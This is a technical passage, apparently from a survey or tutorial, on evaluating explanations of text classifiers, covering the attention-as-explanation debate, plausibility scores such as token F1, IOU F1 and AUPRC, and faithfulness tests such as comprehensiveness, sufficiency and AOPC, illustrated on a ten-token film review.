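Researchers long presented attention weights as explanations without checking them. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of token importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They mainly tested bidirectional recurrent networks.

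Kendall's $\tau$ is a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention weights had an average $\tau$ of 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the change in prediction from deleting each word. In a simpler network that doesn't carry information between words, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. This difference suggests that the agreement is weak because the first network mixes information across the text. The vector at the position of "superb" then also reflects the words around it, so a high attention weight there need not mean that "superb" itself was important.

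Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained networks while leaving everything else fixed. In one negative review, the network gave a high weight to "waste". They found other weights, concentrated on words such as "was", that left the predicted probability of a positive label at 0.01. They could easily find such substitutes on many datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitutions. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights that an experimenter inserts by hand, separately for each text, don't belong to any model that training could produce. Another possible explanation also doesn't show that the original is wrong, because in their view attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

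In one of their own tests, networks with equal weights on every word did almost as well on two news datasets as networks with learned attention (F1 of 0.960 against 0.964 on AG News), so the learned weights can explain little about the predictions there. In another test, they used the learned weights to guide a simple network that treats each word separately. On IMDb, this network scored 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and only 0.700 with weights from a model they had trained to make similar predictions with different attention. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. This does not establish faithfulness, however, because a weight can help a second network without showing what the first one relied on.

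Later work has mostly agreed with the critics on this narrower point. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites the alternative weights that Wiegreffe and Pinter obtained by training as a sign that attention is not always faithful. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical comparison with gradients and LIME, concludes that attention weights can mislead as explanations and recommends post-hoc methods. Carvallo et al. (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, still call the debate ongoing. An evaluator can reasonably test attention alongside other methods, but has no grounds for assuming in advance that it is faithful. The question hardly matters in FRESH, where the scores only have to produce a useful selection.

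### From scores to a rationale

BERT and similar models often split a word into pieces and score each piece, whereas people mark whole words. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues added up the attention weights of a word's pieces. Suppose a model splits "superb" into "super" and "b", with scores of 0.5 and 0.4. The sum, 0.9, makes "superb" the highest-scoring word in the ten-token review, but the mean, 0.45, would put it behind "drags" at 0.6 and "acting" at 0.5. Summing favors words that split into many pieces, such as rare names, while averaging can lower a word's score too much when only one piece matters. The evaluator should choose a rule before looking at the results and apply it to every method.

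The next step is to decide which words to keep. Three rules applied to the scores of the ten-token review give three different rationales.

| Rule | Rationale | Words shared with the human rationale "acting is superb" |
|---|---|---|
| Top three words | drags, acting, superb | 2 of 3 |
| Every word above 0.25 | drags, acting, superb, throughout | 2 of 3 |
| Three-word span with the highest total | acting is superb | 3 of 3 |

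The span is selected here because its scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 add up to 1.6, the highest total for any three neighboring words. A single span would miss much of the evidence in a long review where it is scattered over several paragraphs. In the FRESH experiments, selecting separate top words gave slightly better label predictions overall than selecting spans, though not on every dataset.

With a top-$k$ rule, the evaluator also has to set $k$. DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, while Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues used the average share of the text that the rationales cover, rounded to the nearest 10%. Both averages depend on whose rationales are included. In Movie Reviews, the rationales cover 9.4% of the training text, but Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues arrived at 31%, presumably from the exhaustive rationales for the test reviews.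 For a review of 774 tokens, 9.4% keeps about 73 tokens and 31% keeps about 240.

Brinner and Zarrieß instead report some results with $k$ set to the number of tokens that people marked in the test text. This makes rankings easier to compare, but it gives the system information it would not have in practice.

A top-$k$ rule always highlights something, even in a comment with no evidence of abuse. A threshold can return an empty rationale, which may be correct. However, a cut-off that suits LIME may be meaningless for attention weights, which shrink as texts get longer because they must sum to one. If a method gives signed scores, the evaluator should also decide whether to keep only words that raise the label's probability. In the example, this would exclude "drags" if its true score were −0.6.

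### Whether to train on human marks

If people have marked the tokens that support each label in the training texts, a developer can use these rationales to train the system to identify such tokens. *Less Is Moral* (2026), which detects moral themes in text, trains a selector to predict whether each token lies inside a human rationale. It then combines the selector's output with the model's attention weights, so tokens outside the predicted rationale can still affect the label.

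A common alternative adds a second term to the training loss of an ordinary classifier:

$$L = L_c + \lambda L_r$$

$L_c$ measures errors in the label, $L_r$ measures the distance between the model's attention and the human marks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training on both terms is meant to make the classifier rely on the words that people consider evidence.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked whether it does. They trained a classifier on SST with the extra term applied to the attention of its top layer, then measured how often a human-marked token outscored an unmarked one. The figure rose from 36% to 79% when tokens were scored by the top layer's attention weights, but stayed at 58% when they were scored by DecompX, an attribution method that follows information through all the layers. The training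 had changed the attention weights without much changing the rest of the computation.

Ferreira and colleagues could shift the other attributions by requiring a close match with a measure that combines attention across all layers. The DecompX figure then rose to 77%, but the label F1 on SST fell from 94.4 to 91.1. Forcing a classifier to rely on human evidence seems possible, with some loss of accuracy.

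Training on marks can still improve label predictions, especially when training texts are few. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, tested whether these gains come from the marks themselves. For each training text, they replaced the human marks with an equal number of random tokens, chosen where possible from outside the marks. Random tokens often brought similar gains when they trained BERT and its relative DeBERTa on sentiment, hate speech and stance detection. They suspect that the extra term acts as noise that keeps a model from memorizing its training data. As support, they trained models on texts with shuffled labels, which a model can learn only by memorizing. Models without the extra term soon began to overfit, while models with it did not, whether the target tokens were human-marked or random.

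Human-marked tokens did work better than random ones when the data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the sentence-ending punctuation in some of 500 film reviews, using exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. When they altered 75% of the reviews, BERT's label F1 on normal reviews was 0.55 without the extra term. One version of the term raised it to 0.57 with random tokens and 0.83 with human-marked tokens.

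The shortcut still strongly affected predictions. Even when only 25% of the training reviews were altered, BERT trained with human marks scored just 0.27 on test reviews whose punctuation pointed to the wrong label, compared with 0.09 with random tokens and 0.07 without the extra term. The benefit of human marks also varied with the model and the form of the loss.

SHAP estimates each token's contribution over many combinations of the other tokens. Across the ordinary datasets, its explanations did not change along with the models' attention. Either the models' reasoning had changed little or SHAP could not detect the change. Either way, attention that resembles human highlighting after such training is poor evidence that the classifier uses the highlighted words.

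Training a selector on marks that cover only part of the evidence also makes it select too little of it. Brinner and Zarrieß trained a model directly on the original marks in Movie Reviews and tested it on the exhaustive ones. This model ranked individual tokens better than their own model, which was trained without marks, but matched whole spans less well. They attribute the weaker span matching to the mismatch between the two sets of marks.

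It is safest for a benchmark to report systems trained with human marks separately from those trained without them, since training on the marks gives a system an advantage in matching the annotators' habits. Anyone who attributes better label predictions to human marks should also train a version with randomly chosen tokens marked instead, which requires no further annotation.

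## Scoring the tokens against human marks

An evaluator can measure plausibility by comparing the tokens a system supplies with the tokens humans marked in the same texts. Token F1 compares individual tokens, IOU F1 compares whole spans, and AUPRC measures how highly a system's soft scores rank the marked tokens. All three depend on details that differ between papers. For example, two common versions of IOU F1 can give the same rationale scores of 0 and 0.80.

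### The three scores on one review

In the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb throughout .", the annotator marked "acting is superb". The system's three highest-scoring tokens are "superb" (0.9), "drags" (0.6) and "acting" (0.5). With $S$ for the system's tokens and $H$ for the human-marked ones, precision and recall are

$$P = \frac{|S \cap H|}{|S|} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap H|}{|H|} = \frac{2}{3}$$

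and token F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = 0.67$$

Token F1 takes no account of whether the selected tokens form a readable phrase. IOU F1 does, because the evaluator first joins neighboring selected tokens into spans. The overlap between a system span $A$ and a human span $B$ is their intersection divided by their union:

$$\text{IOU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

DeYoung and colleagues borrowed this measure from computer vision. They count a system span as a match if its IOU with any human span is above 0.5, and compute an F1 score from the matches. In the example, the system's three tokens are separate one-word spans. "Drags" doesn't overlap the human span, and "acting" and "superb" each cover one of the human span's three tokens, for an IOU of 0.33. No span matches, so IOU F1 is 0.

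AUPRC needs no decision about how many tokens to keep. The evaluator goes down the system's ranking, calculates precision and recall after each token, and measures the area under the resulting curve. A common way of doing this, called average precision, takes the precision at the rank of each marked token and averages the results. "Superb" ranks first, "acting" third and "is" fifth, so

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{5}\right) = 0.76$$

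On a long text, random scores give an average precision close to the share of tokens that people marked, which is 0.30 in this example. Random scores do better on a short text, because a marked token that happens to rank first has a precision of 1. Their average precision over every possible ranking of these ten tokens is 0.45. The system's 0.76 is well above that, but the margin is smaller than it would be against 0.30.

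### How many tokens to keep

Token F1 and IOU F1 need a hard selection of tokens, so a system that produces soft scores needs a cutoff. The choice of cutoff matters a great deal, even in the ten-token review.

| Tokens kept | Rationale | Token F1 | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | drags; acting; superb | 0.67 | 0 |
| 5 | drags; acting is superb throughout | 0.75 | 0.67 |
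| 10 | the whole review | 0.46 | 0 |

With five tokens, "is" fills the gap between "acting" and "superb". The resulting four-word span has an IOU of 0.75 with the human span, and IOU F1 rises from 0 to 0.67. The soft scores are the same in every row.

Selecting the whole review still gives a token F1 of 0.46. If people marked a share $s$ of a text, selecting all of the text has a precision of $s$ and a recall of 1, so its token F1 is $2s/(1+s)$. A system that scores below this does worse than one that selects everything.

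Researchers use different rules to decide which tokens to keep. Mathew and colleagues took the top five tokens of each post in HateXplain, because the average human rationale has about five. *Why Is It Hate Speech?* (2022), which uses the same dataset, kept tokens with scores above 0.5. If those scores are attention weights that sum to one, at most one token per post can pass. In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) kept the top 20% of the tokens in each film review.

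The rule for how many tokens to select can also change which attribution method scores highest. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, trained one classifier for each of four attribution methods, pushing that method's scores towards the human marks. They then selected either a fixed number of tokens or those above a threshold. On BullySent, a set of posts that mix Hindi and English, LIME's overlap with the human marks was 0.27 with a fixed number of tokens, against 0.14 for the next best method. With a threshold, LIME scored 0.11, and integrated gradients and attention both scored 0.12.

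Brinner and Zarrieß average token F1 over 19 cut-offs, from the top 5% of tokens to the top 95%, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off. This average is harder to interpret because even a perfect ranking can't reach 1. If people marked 31% of a text, ranking every marked token above every unmarked one would give an average of only about 0.67. On Movie Reviews, where people marked roughly that share, Brinner and Zarrieß's model scored 0.466 and random scoring got 0.326. When they instead kept as many tokens as people had marked, the figures were 0.544 and 0.312, which separates the model from chance more clearly.

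### What counts as a matching span

The threshold of 0.5 is a convention, and Storek and colleagues used 0.1. At 0.1, "acting" and "superb" both match the human span. Two of the system's three spans are then correct, and the one human span has been found, so IOU F1 is 0.80. This assumes that a human span counts as found only once, however many system spans match it. An implementation that counts both matches towards recall would get a recall of 2, which is impossible because a proportion cannot exceed 1.

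Other papers use similar names for different calculations. Brinner and Zarrieß use no threshold. They calculate precision by finding each system span's highest IOU with any human span and averaging these values. They calculate recall in the same way, starting from the human spans. In the example, precision is 0.22 (the average of 0, 0.33 and 0.33), recall is 0.33, and the F1 score is 0.27.

Qureshi and colleagues report plain token overlap, without forming spans. The system and human token sets share two of the four tokens in their union, so the overlap is 0.50. In their appendix, Muscato and colleagues define IOU F1 as $2 \cdot \text{IOU}/(1 + \text{IOU})$, with the overlap also taken over all tokens. This is equivalent to token F1, but their reported IOU F1 and token F1 scores differ, so their code must have computed something else.

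| Score for "drags", "acting" and "superb" against "acting is superb" | Value |
|---|---|
| IOU F1 with a threshold of 0.5 | 0 |
| IOU F1 without a threshold | 0.27 |
| Plain token overlap | 0.50 |
| Token F1, or IOU F1 by the appendix formula | 0.67 |
| IOU F1 with a threshold of 0.1 | 0.80 |

Scoring spans also affects how methods compare. On Movie Reviews, with each method selecting as many tokens as people had marked, Brinner and Zarrieß measured a token F1 of 0.371 for integrated gradients and 0.377 for occlusion, which scores tokens by the effect of hiding them. The span scores were 0.009 for integrated gradients and 0.079 for occlusion. Both methods found about the same number of marked tokens, but occlusion found more of them next to each other. That difference may matter more than a few points of token F1 to a reader who has to make sense of the highlighting.

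### Averaging over texts

A system's overall score depends on how the evaluator combines results across texts. Suppose a short review has 3 marked tokens and the system selects exactly those. A long review has 150 marked tokens, and the system selects 150 tokens, of which only 30 are marked. The F1 scores are 1 and 0.20, which average 0.60. Pooling the tokens of both reviews gives 33 correct tokens out of 153 selected and 153 marked, for an F1 of 0.22. Averaging by text is usually better if each text represents one decision that somebody has to check, because pooling lets a few long texts dominate the score.

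Published figures can indicate how a paper averaged F1. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports a precision of 0.937 and a recall of 0.579 on HateXplain. Their harmonic mean is 0.716, but the reported token F1 is 0.651. This difference would be expected if the team computed F1 for each post and then averaged the scores.

Texts in which the annotators marked nothing, such as harmless comments, need their own scoring rule. If the system also selects nothing, precision and recall are both 0/0. Counting these cases as perfect can raise the average considerably, but leaving out all unmarked texts hides any words the system wrongly highlights in them. The clearest approach is to exclude unmarked texts from the F1 score and report separately how often the system highlights something in them.

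### Two ways to measure the same area

Software packages also differ in how they compute AUPRC. PyTorch's evaluation library treats it as another name for average precision. ferret, a Python toolkit for evaluating explanations, joins the points of the curve with straight lines and measures the area beneath them. In the example, this gives 0.71 instead of 0.76. The difference can be much larger when many tokens have the same score.

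If a method gives every token the same score, the precision-recall curve has only two points. Precision is 1 by convention at a recall of 0, and it is $s$, the share of tokens that people marked, at a recall of 1. The area under the straight line between them is $(1+s)/2$, so the method gets an AUPRC of at least 0.5, even on a text where people marked only one token in a hundred. Its average precision on that text would be 0.01.

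### One method in two papers

These choices and differences in training make it unsafe to compare scores across papers. Storek and colleagues trained a select-then-predict model while randomly replacing unimportant words in its rationales to stop the selector from exploiting quirks of the predictor. On Movie Reviews, they reported a token F1 of 0.386 and an IOU F1 of 0.344, compared with 0.364 and 0.309 without the replacements.

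Brinner and Zarrieß included a method of this kind in their comparison on Movie Reviews. With the human number of tokens, it had a token F1 of 0.492 and an IOU F1 of 0.044. Averaged over the 19 cut-offs, the scores were 0.440 and 0.107. Compared with the results in the original paper, the method looks better at finding tokens and much worse at finding spans. The two systems differed, with one predicting labels at 86% accuracy and the other at an F1 of 0.95, so scoring rules probably explain only part of the gap, and the published averages alone are not enough to work out how much.

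Anyone comparing a new system with an old one should therefore run both through the same scoring code. Publishing the selected tokens and soft scores for every test text would be even better, because others could apply a different threshold or set of human marks without retraining anything.

### ERASER's results for hard selection

DeYoung and colleagues tested four systems that make hard selections. Two are trained jointly, as in Lei and colleagues' 2016 system, one on labels alone and the other on labels and human marks. The other two are two-stage pipelines trained on human marks. One uses recurrent networks, and the other, BERT-to-BERT, uses BERT for both stages. Each cell gives IOU F1, then token F1.

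| Dataset | Joint training, labels only | Joint training with marks | Recurrent pipeline | BERT-to-BERT | Token F1 for selecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.119 / 0.123 | 0.455 / 0.468 | 0.03 |
| BoolQ | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.050 / 0.127 | 0.052 / 0.134 | 0.12 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.012 / 0.322 | 0.124 / 0.285 | 0.063 / 0.139 | 0.075 / 0.145 | 0.41 |
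| FEVER | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.218 / 0.234 | 0.540 / 0.523 | 0.835 / 0.812 | 0.33 |
| MultiRC | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.271 / 0.456 | 0.136 / 0.140 | 0.416 / 0.412 | 0.30 |
| CoS-E | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.255 / 0.331 | – | 0.389 / 0.519 | 0.42 |
| e-SNLI | 0.261 / 0.379 | 0.693 / 0.692 | – | 0.704 / 0.701 | 0.43 |

The last column is an estimate, $2s/(1+s)$, where $s$ is the share of the training text that people marked. For Movie Reviews, $s$ is instead 26%, the share implied by the AUPRC of random scores on the test reviews, which people marked more fully.

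The highest scores are for BERT-to-BERT on FEVER, where both the annotators and the pipeline selected whole sentences. Its token F1 of 0.812 is not far below the human figure of 0.871. On Movie Reviews, where people marked phrases, the same design scored 0.145. On BoolQ it did about as well as highlighting the entire article would. The scores therefore reflect how well a system's units match the annotators' units as much as its ability to find evidence.

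The system trained only on labels predicted sentiment in Movie Reviews with an F1 of 0.920. Its rationales had the highest token F1 of the four systems, 0.322, but an IOU F1 of almost zero. Selecting scattered words would produce this pattern, and so would selecting nearly everything, because one long span matches no marked phrase. The token F1 is weak evidence that the system found the right words, because it is below the estimate for selecting everything. Training on human marks as well as labels lowered token F1 slightly but raised IOU F1 to 0.124.

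Several of the zero token F1 scores come from failed training. DeYoung and colleagues say that the label-only system's selections degenerated on MultiRC and CoS-E. On FEVER, the system also had a token F1 of zero but a label F1 of 0.718, so its predictions can't have been based on the evidence that people marked. They may have been based on the wording of the claims, which can reveal whether a claim is true. A good label score is weak evidence of a good rationale, and DeYoung and colleagues also found no strong relation between the two.

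### ERASER's results for soft scores

For soft scores, DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset and ranked its input tokens by attention, by gradients and with LIME. They also ranked the tokens at random ten times and averaged the results. The table gives AUPRC.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
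| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

All three methods score highest on CoS-E, but attention beats the random scores in the last column by only 0.012, and gradients and LIME do worse than random. The random score is surprisingly high. People marked about 27% of the tokens, and the effect of short texts would raise the chance level only to about 0.33. DeYoung and colleagues don't explain why the random score is higher than that. Evaluators should therefore always measure the random baseline with the same code and texts rather than infer it from the share of tokens marked.

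The method that best matches human marks varies by dataset. It is attention on Movie Reviews and MultiRC, and LIME on FEVER and e-SNLI. On CoS-E, LIME matches the marks least, but removing its top tokens lowers the classifier's confidence more than removing any other method's top tokens, so the words that most affect the classifier's predictions are apparently not the ones people marked.

Attention scores about 36 times the random baseline on Evidence Inference and 7 times on BoolQ, while gradients and LIME do no better than chance. The paper's appendix doesn't explain this, but tied scores are a possible reason. If attention gave every token the same weight and the curve's points were joined with straight lines, the AUPRC would be 0.507 on Evidence Inference, where 1.3% of tokens are marked, and 0.533 on BoolQ, where 6.6% are. The reported values are 0.506 and 0.525.

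Ties are plausible because attention weights shrink as texts get longer, and in texts of thousands of tokens most weights may round to the same value. Removing the tokens with the most attention also changed the predictions hardly more than removing random ones, as one would expect if the ranking held little information. Only the original scores could confirm the ties, and until someone checks them, these two figures are not good evidence that attention is highest on the tokens people mark.

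### When annotators disagree

All these scores assume a single set of correct tokens. With several annotators per text, the evaluator has to combine their marks or compare the system with each person separately. Suppose three people annotate the ten-token review. One marks "acting is superb", another "superb" and the third "superb throughout". A majority vote keeps only "superb". The union, which includes every token that anyone marked, is "acting is superb throughout". A soft reference scores each token by the share of annotators who marked it, so "superb" gets 1, while "acting", "is" and "throughout" get 0.33 each.

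The system's scores for the same review depend on the reference.

| Reference | Token F1 | IOU F1 (threshold 0.5) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: "acting is superb" | 0.67 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Majority: "superb" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Union: "acting is superb throughout" | 0.57 | 0 | 0.80 |

The majority reference gives the system a perfect ranking and the lowest token F1. A soft reference keeps more information, but precision and recall normally require a yes or no for each token, so evaluators who use a soft reference have to say how they count partial marks.

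"Majority" can mean different things. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* includes a token if at least half of the available annotators marked it. In HateXplain posts with marks from three people, a token therefore needs two votes. In posts with marks from only two, it needs one, so the "majority" is the union of their marks. Requiring more than half would limit the selection in these two-person posts to tokens that both people marked.

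Muscato and colleagues studied how the choice of reference affects hate-speech classifiers. They used two existing methods that train BERT on human marks. Masked Rationale Prediction, introduced in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, hides some of the marks and trains the model to predict them before it learns the labels. Supervised Rational Attention, from the 2025 work on aligning attention, trains the attention weights to match the marks. The table shows some of the results on HateXplain.

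| Method and marks used in training | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked Rationale Prediction, majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| Masked Rationale Prediction, union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| Supervised Rational Attention, majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| Supervised Rational Attention, union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
| Supervised Rational Attention, random tokens | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
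| Supervised Rational Attention, soft marks | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

For Masked Rationale Prediction, IOU F1 was more than three times as high with union marks as with majority marks, while AUPRC was two thirds lower. This doesn't establish that changing the reference alone can reverse a verdict, because the majority rows repeat figures from earlier papers, whereas Muscato and colleagues trained the union versions themselves. The row labels describe the marks used in training, and it is unclear whether the marks used for scoring also changed.

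The figures are also hard to reconcile. An AUPRC of 0.239 is about what random scores would get at the average share of marked tokens in HateXplain, yet the same model's hard selections agreed with people fairly well. One set of soft scores would be unlikely to produce both results, so the setups probably differed in other ways too. Training on random tokens also gave the highest IOU F1 in the table, which is odd unless the sampling favored tokens that people had marked.

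The safer finding is that the three scores don't measure the same thing. Across about ten configurations on HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between IOU F1 and token F1, but only 0.01 between IOU F1 and AUPRC. On the Portuguese comments in HateBRXplain, where annotators agreed more, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.35. Ten configurations are too few for precise estimates, but a paper that reports only one score could easily mislead readers about the others.

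Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer marks generally improve results and recommend them for subjective tasks, but their data support this unevenly. For Supervised Rational Attention on HateXplain, soft marks raised token F1 and AUPRC and left IOU F1 about the same. On HateBRXplain, training on majority marks did best on all three metrics, with an IOU F1 of 0.716 compared with 0.429 for the best soft version.

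An evaluator can avoid choosing a combined reference by scoring the system against each annotator and averaging. In the example, the system's token F1 is 0.67, 0.50 and 0.40 against the three annotators, for an average of 0.52. The annotators' average token F1 against each other is also 0.52, so by this standard the system is as good as a person, although it highlighted "drags". Token F1 penalizes that mistake no more than a harmless extra "the", so it is worth looking through a sample of the unmarked tokens that a system selects.

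### Raising agreement by training on the marks

Agreement with human marks is easy to increase by training for it. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* adds a penalty for the squared difference between the human marks and the weights of one attention head in BERT. On HateXplain, this gave an IOU F1 of 0.539, compared with 0.120 for the attention of Mathew and colleagues' BERT model. Accuracy was similar (0.696 against 0.698), as was comprehensiveness, the fall in confidence when the rationale is removed (0.417 against 0.424).

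This compares two ways of using human marks, because Mathew and colleagues had also trained their model's attention on those marks. The team's experiment with the strength of the penalty shows the effect of the training more clearly.

| Weight of the penalty | IOU F1 | Token precision | Token F1 | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.265 | 0.122 | 0.671 |
| 0.05 | 0.397 | 0.831 | 0.540 | 0.670 |
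| 1 | 0.503 | 0.919 | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.938 | 0.648 | 0.683 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.942 | 0.678 | 0.694 |

Even a very small penalty greatly increased agreement, and the label F1 hardly changed. The team found similar gains for every head it tried in the eighth layer, and for every layer from the sixth to the eleventh when it averaged the heads. As in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, the training may have changed the attention weights without much changing what the predictions were based on. Stable label scores can't prove this, since two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons.

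The size of the improvement also depends on the score. On HateXplain, ordinary BERT attention, trained without any marks, had an AUPRC of 0.778, slightly above the new method's 0.753, but an IOU F1 of only 0.130. The new method was therefore no better at ranking marked tokens above the others, and some of its advantage in IOU F1 may come from how it turned weights into a selection. Mathew and colleagues always selected five tokens, while the new method's high precision and lower recall suggest that it selected fewer than people had marked.

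Training on human marks isn't always necessary for high agreement with them. On HateBRXplain, SHAP explanations of a Portuguese version of the language model T5 had an IOU F1 of 0.740 and a token F1 of 0.736. The method with trained attention scored 0.716 and 0.745. The SHAP results come from a 10% sample of the offensive comments, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same texts.

A high score on unseen texts means the system can point to words that people would accept as evidence. It doesn't show whether those words affected the prediction, because neither the human marks nor the formulas contain any information about the classifier. A low score may come from a poor attribution method, or from an accurate one applied to a classifier that relies on a shortcut.

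## Testing whether the classifier relied on the tokens

An evaluator can test whether a classifier relied on certain words by removing them and running the classifier again. The usual tests remove either the rationale (the words given as evidence) or everything else, and measure how far the probability of the predicted label falls. They don't require human annotations, so they work on any text.

### Necessary and sufficient evidence

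Evidence is necessary for a prediction if the classifier would not make the prediction without it. It is sufficient if the classifier would make the prediction from that evidence alone. DeYoung and colleagues express these two ideas as differences in probability:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the probability of the predicted label given the full text $x$, $m(x \setminus r)$ is its probability without the rationale $r$, and $m(r)$ is its probability given only the rationale. The label is always the one predicted from the full text, even if that label is wrong or the classifier predicts a different one from the shortened text.

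A high comprehensiveness score indicates that the prediction depended on the rationale's tokens, and a low sufficiency score indicates that those tokens were enough to support it. A perfectly sufficient rationale therefore has a sufficiency score of zero. The comprehensiveness score measures an effect on the classifier and is unrelated to whether human marks are "comprehensive".

Evidence can be necessary without being sufficient. Carton and colleagues give an example from e-SNLI in which a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" down on it in the hypothesis. Annotators had highlighted those two words. Removing them lowered the predicted label's probability by 0.999, so the classifier needed them, but keeping only them lowered it by 0.998, so they were not enough on their own.

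The two scores can even rank a pair of rationales in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Their example has four input features, and each rationale selects two. Scaled to probabilities, with 1.00 for the full input, it gives these results:

| Rationale | Probability with only the rationale | Probability without the rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
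|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 have better sufficiency, while features 3 and 4 have better comprehensiveness. Highlighting words can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators should choose which of these claims to test based on the intended use. Someone who wants to know how a classifier would behave without actors' names needs comprehensiveness, while sufficiency is more useful to a person who will read only the highlighted words.

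### The tests on the ten-token review

Suppose the classifier gives a 0.80 probability that "The plot drags but the acting is superb throughout ." is positive. The system's rationale is again its three highest-scoring tokens, "superb", "drags" and "acting", and the human rationale is "acting is superb". The probabilities for the shortened texts are also invented.

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of positive | Score |
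|---|---|---|
| Everything except "drags", "acting" and "superb" | 0.55 | Comprehensiveness 0.25 |
| Only "drags", "acting" and "superb" | 0.70 | Sufficiency 0.10 |
| Only "acting is superb" | 0.95 | Sufficiency −0.15 |

The value is negative because the human span leaves out the complaint about the plot, so the classifier is more confident given the span alone than given the whole review. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, read negative sufficiency as support for the claim that the tokens are sufficient. That is reasonable, but a lower score does not make the human span a better account of the prediction. The 0.80 reflects both the praise and the complaint, and a rationale without "drags" cannot explain why the classifier was not more confident. Carton and colleagues avoid rewarding such omissions by counting negative differences as zero.

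Negative comprehensiveness is a warning sign because it means the classifier was more confident in its prediction without the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues call this counterintuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction.

Some papers reverse sufficiency so that higher values are better. Carton and colleagues report $1 - \max(0,\, m(x) - m(r))$, as do Zhao and Aletras (2023) in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. On this scale, the system's rationale scores 0.90 and the human one 1.00. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead measures how often the predicted label stays the same when the classifier sees only the top tokens, so higher is also better. If a paper doesn't state the direction, readers may be able to infer it from the random baseline, since random tokens should normally preserve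 a prediction less well than the most important ones.

### Averaging over several cut-offs

Longer rationales tend to do better on both tests. A rationale that includes the whole text has a sufficiency of zero, and removing it leaves the classifier no text. Comparisons therefore need rationales of equal length, and the evaluator has to choose that length for soft scores.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids relying on a single length. It began as a test for image classifiers, in which, as Shanklin and colleagues describe, the evaluator replaces small squares of the image with random pixels in order of importance. DeYoung and colleagues adapted it to text:

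$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B| + 1} \sum_{k=0}^{|B|} \big[ m(x) - m(x \setminus r_k) \big]$$

$B$ is the set of cut-offs, and $r_k$ contains all tokens ranked above the $k$-th cut-off. ERASER uses the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. For a film review of average length, that means removing about 8, 39, 77, 155 and 387 tokens. At $k = 0$ no tokens have been removed, so the fall is zero. AOPC sufficiency replaces $m(x \setminus r_k)$ with $m(r_k)$.

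The ten-token review is too short for the 1% and 5% cut-offs, but the other three correspond to one, two and five tokens.

| Words removed | Probability of positive | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 |
| superb | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| superb, drags | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| superb, drags, acting, throughout, is | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The average fall is 0.85/4, or 0.21. Leaving out the zero step would raise it to 0.28, so scores can't be compared between papers that handle this step differently.

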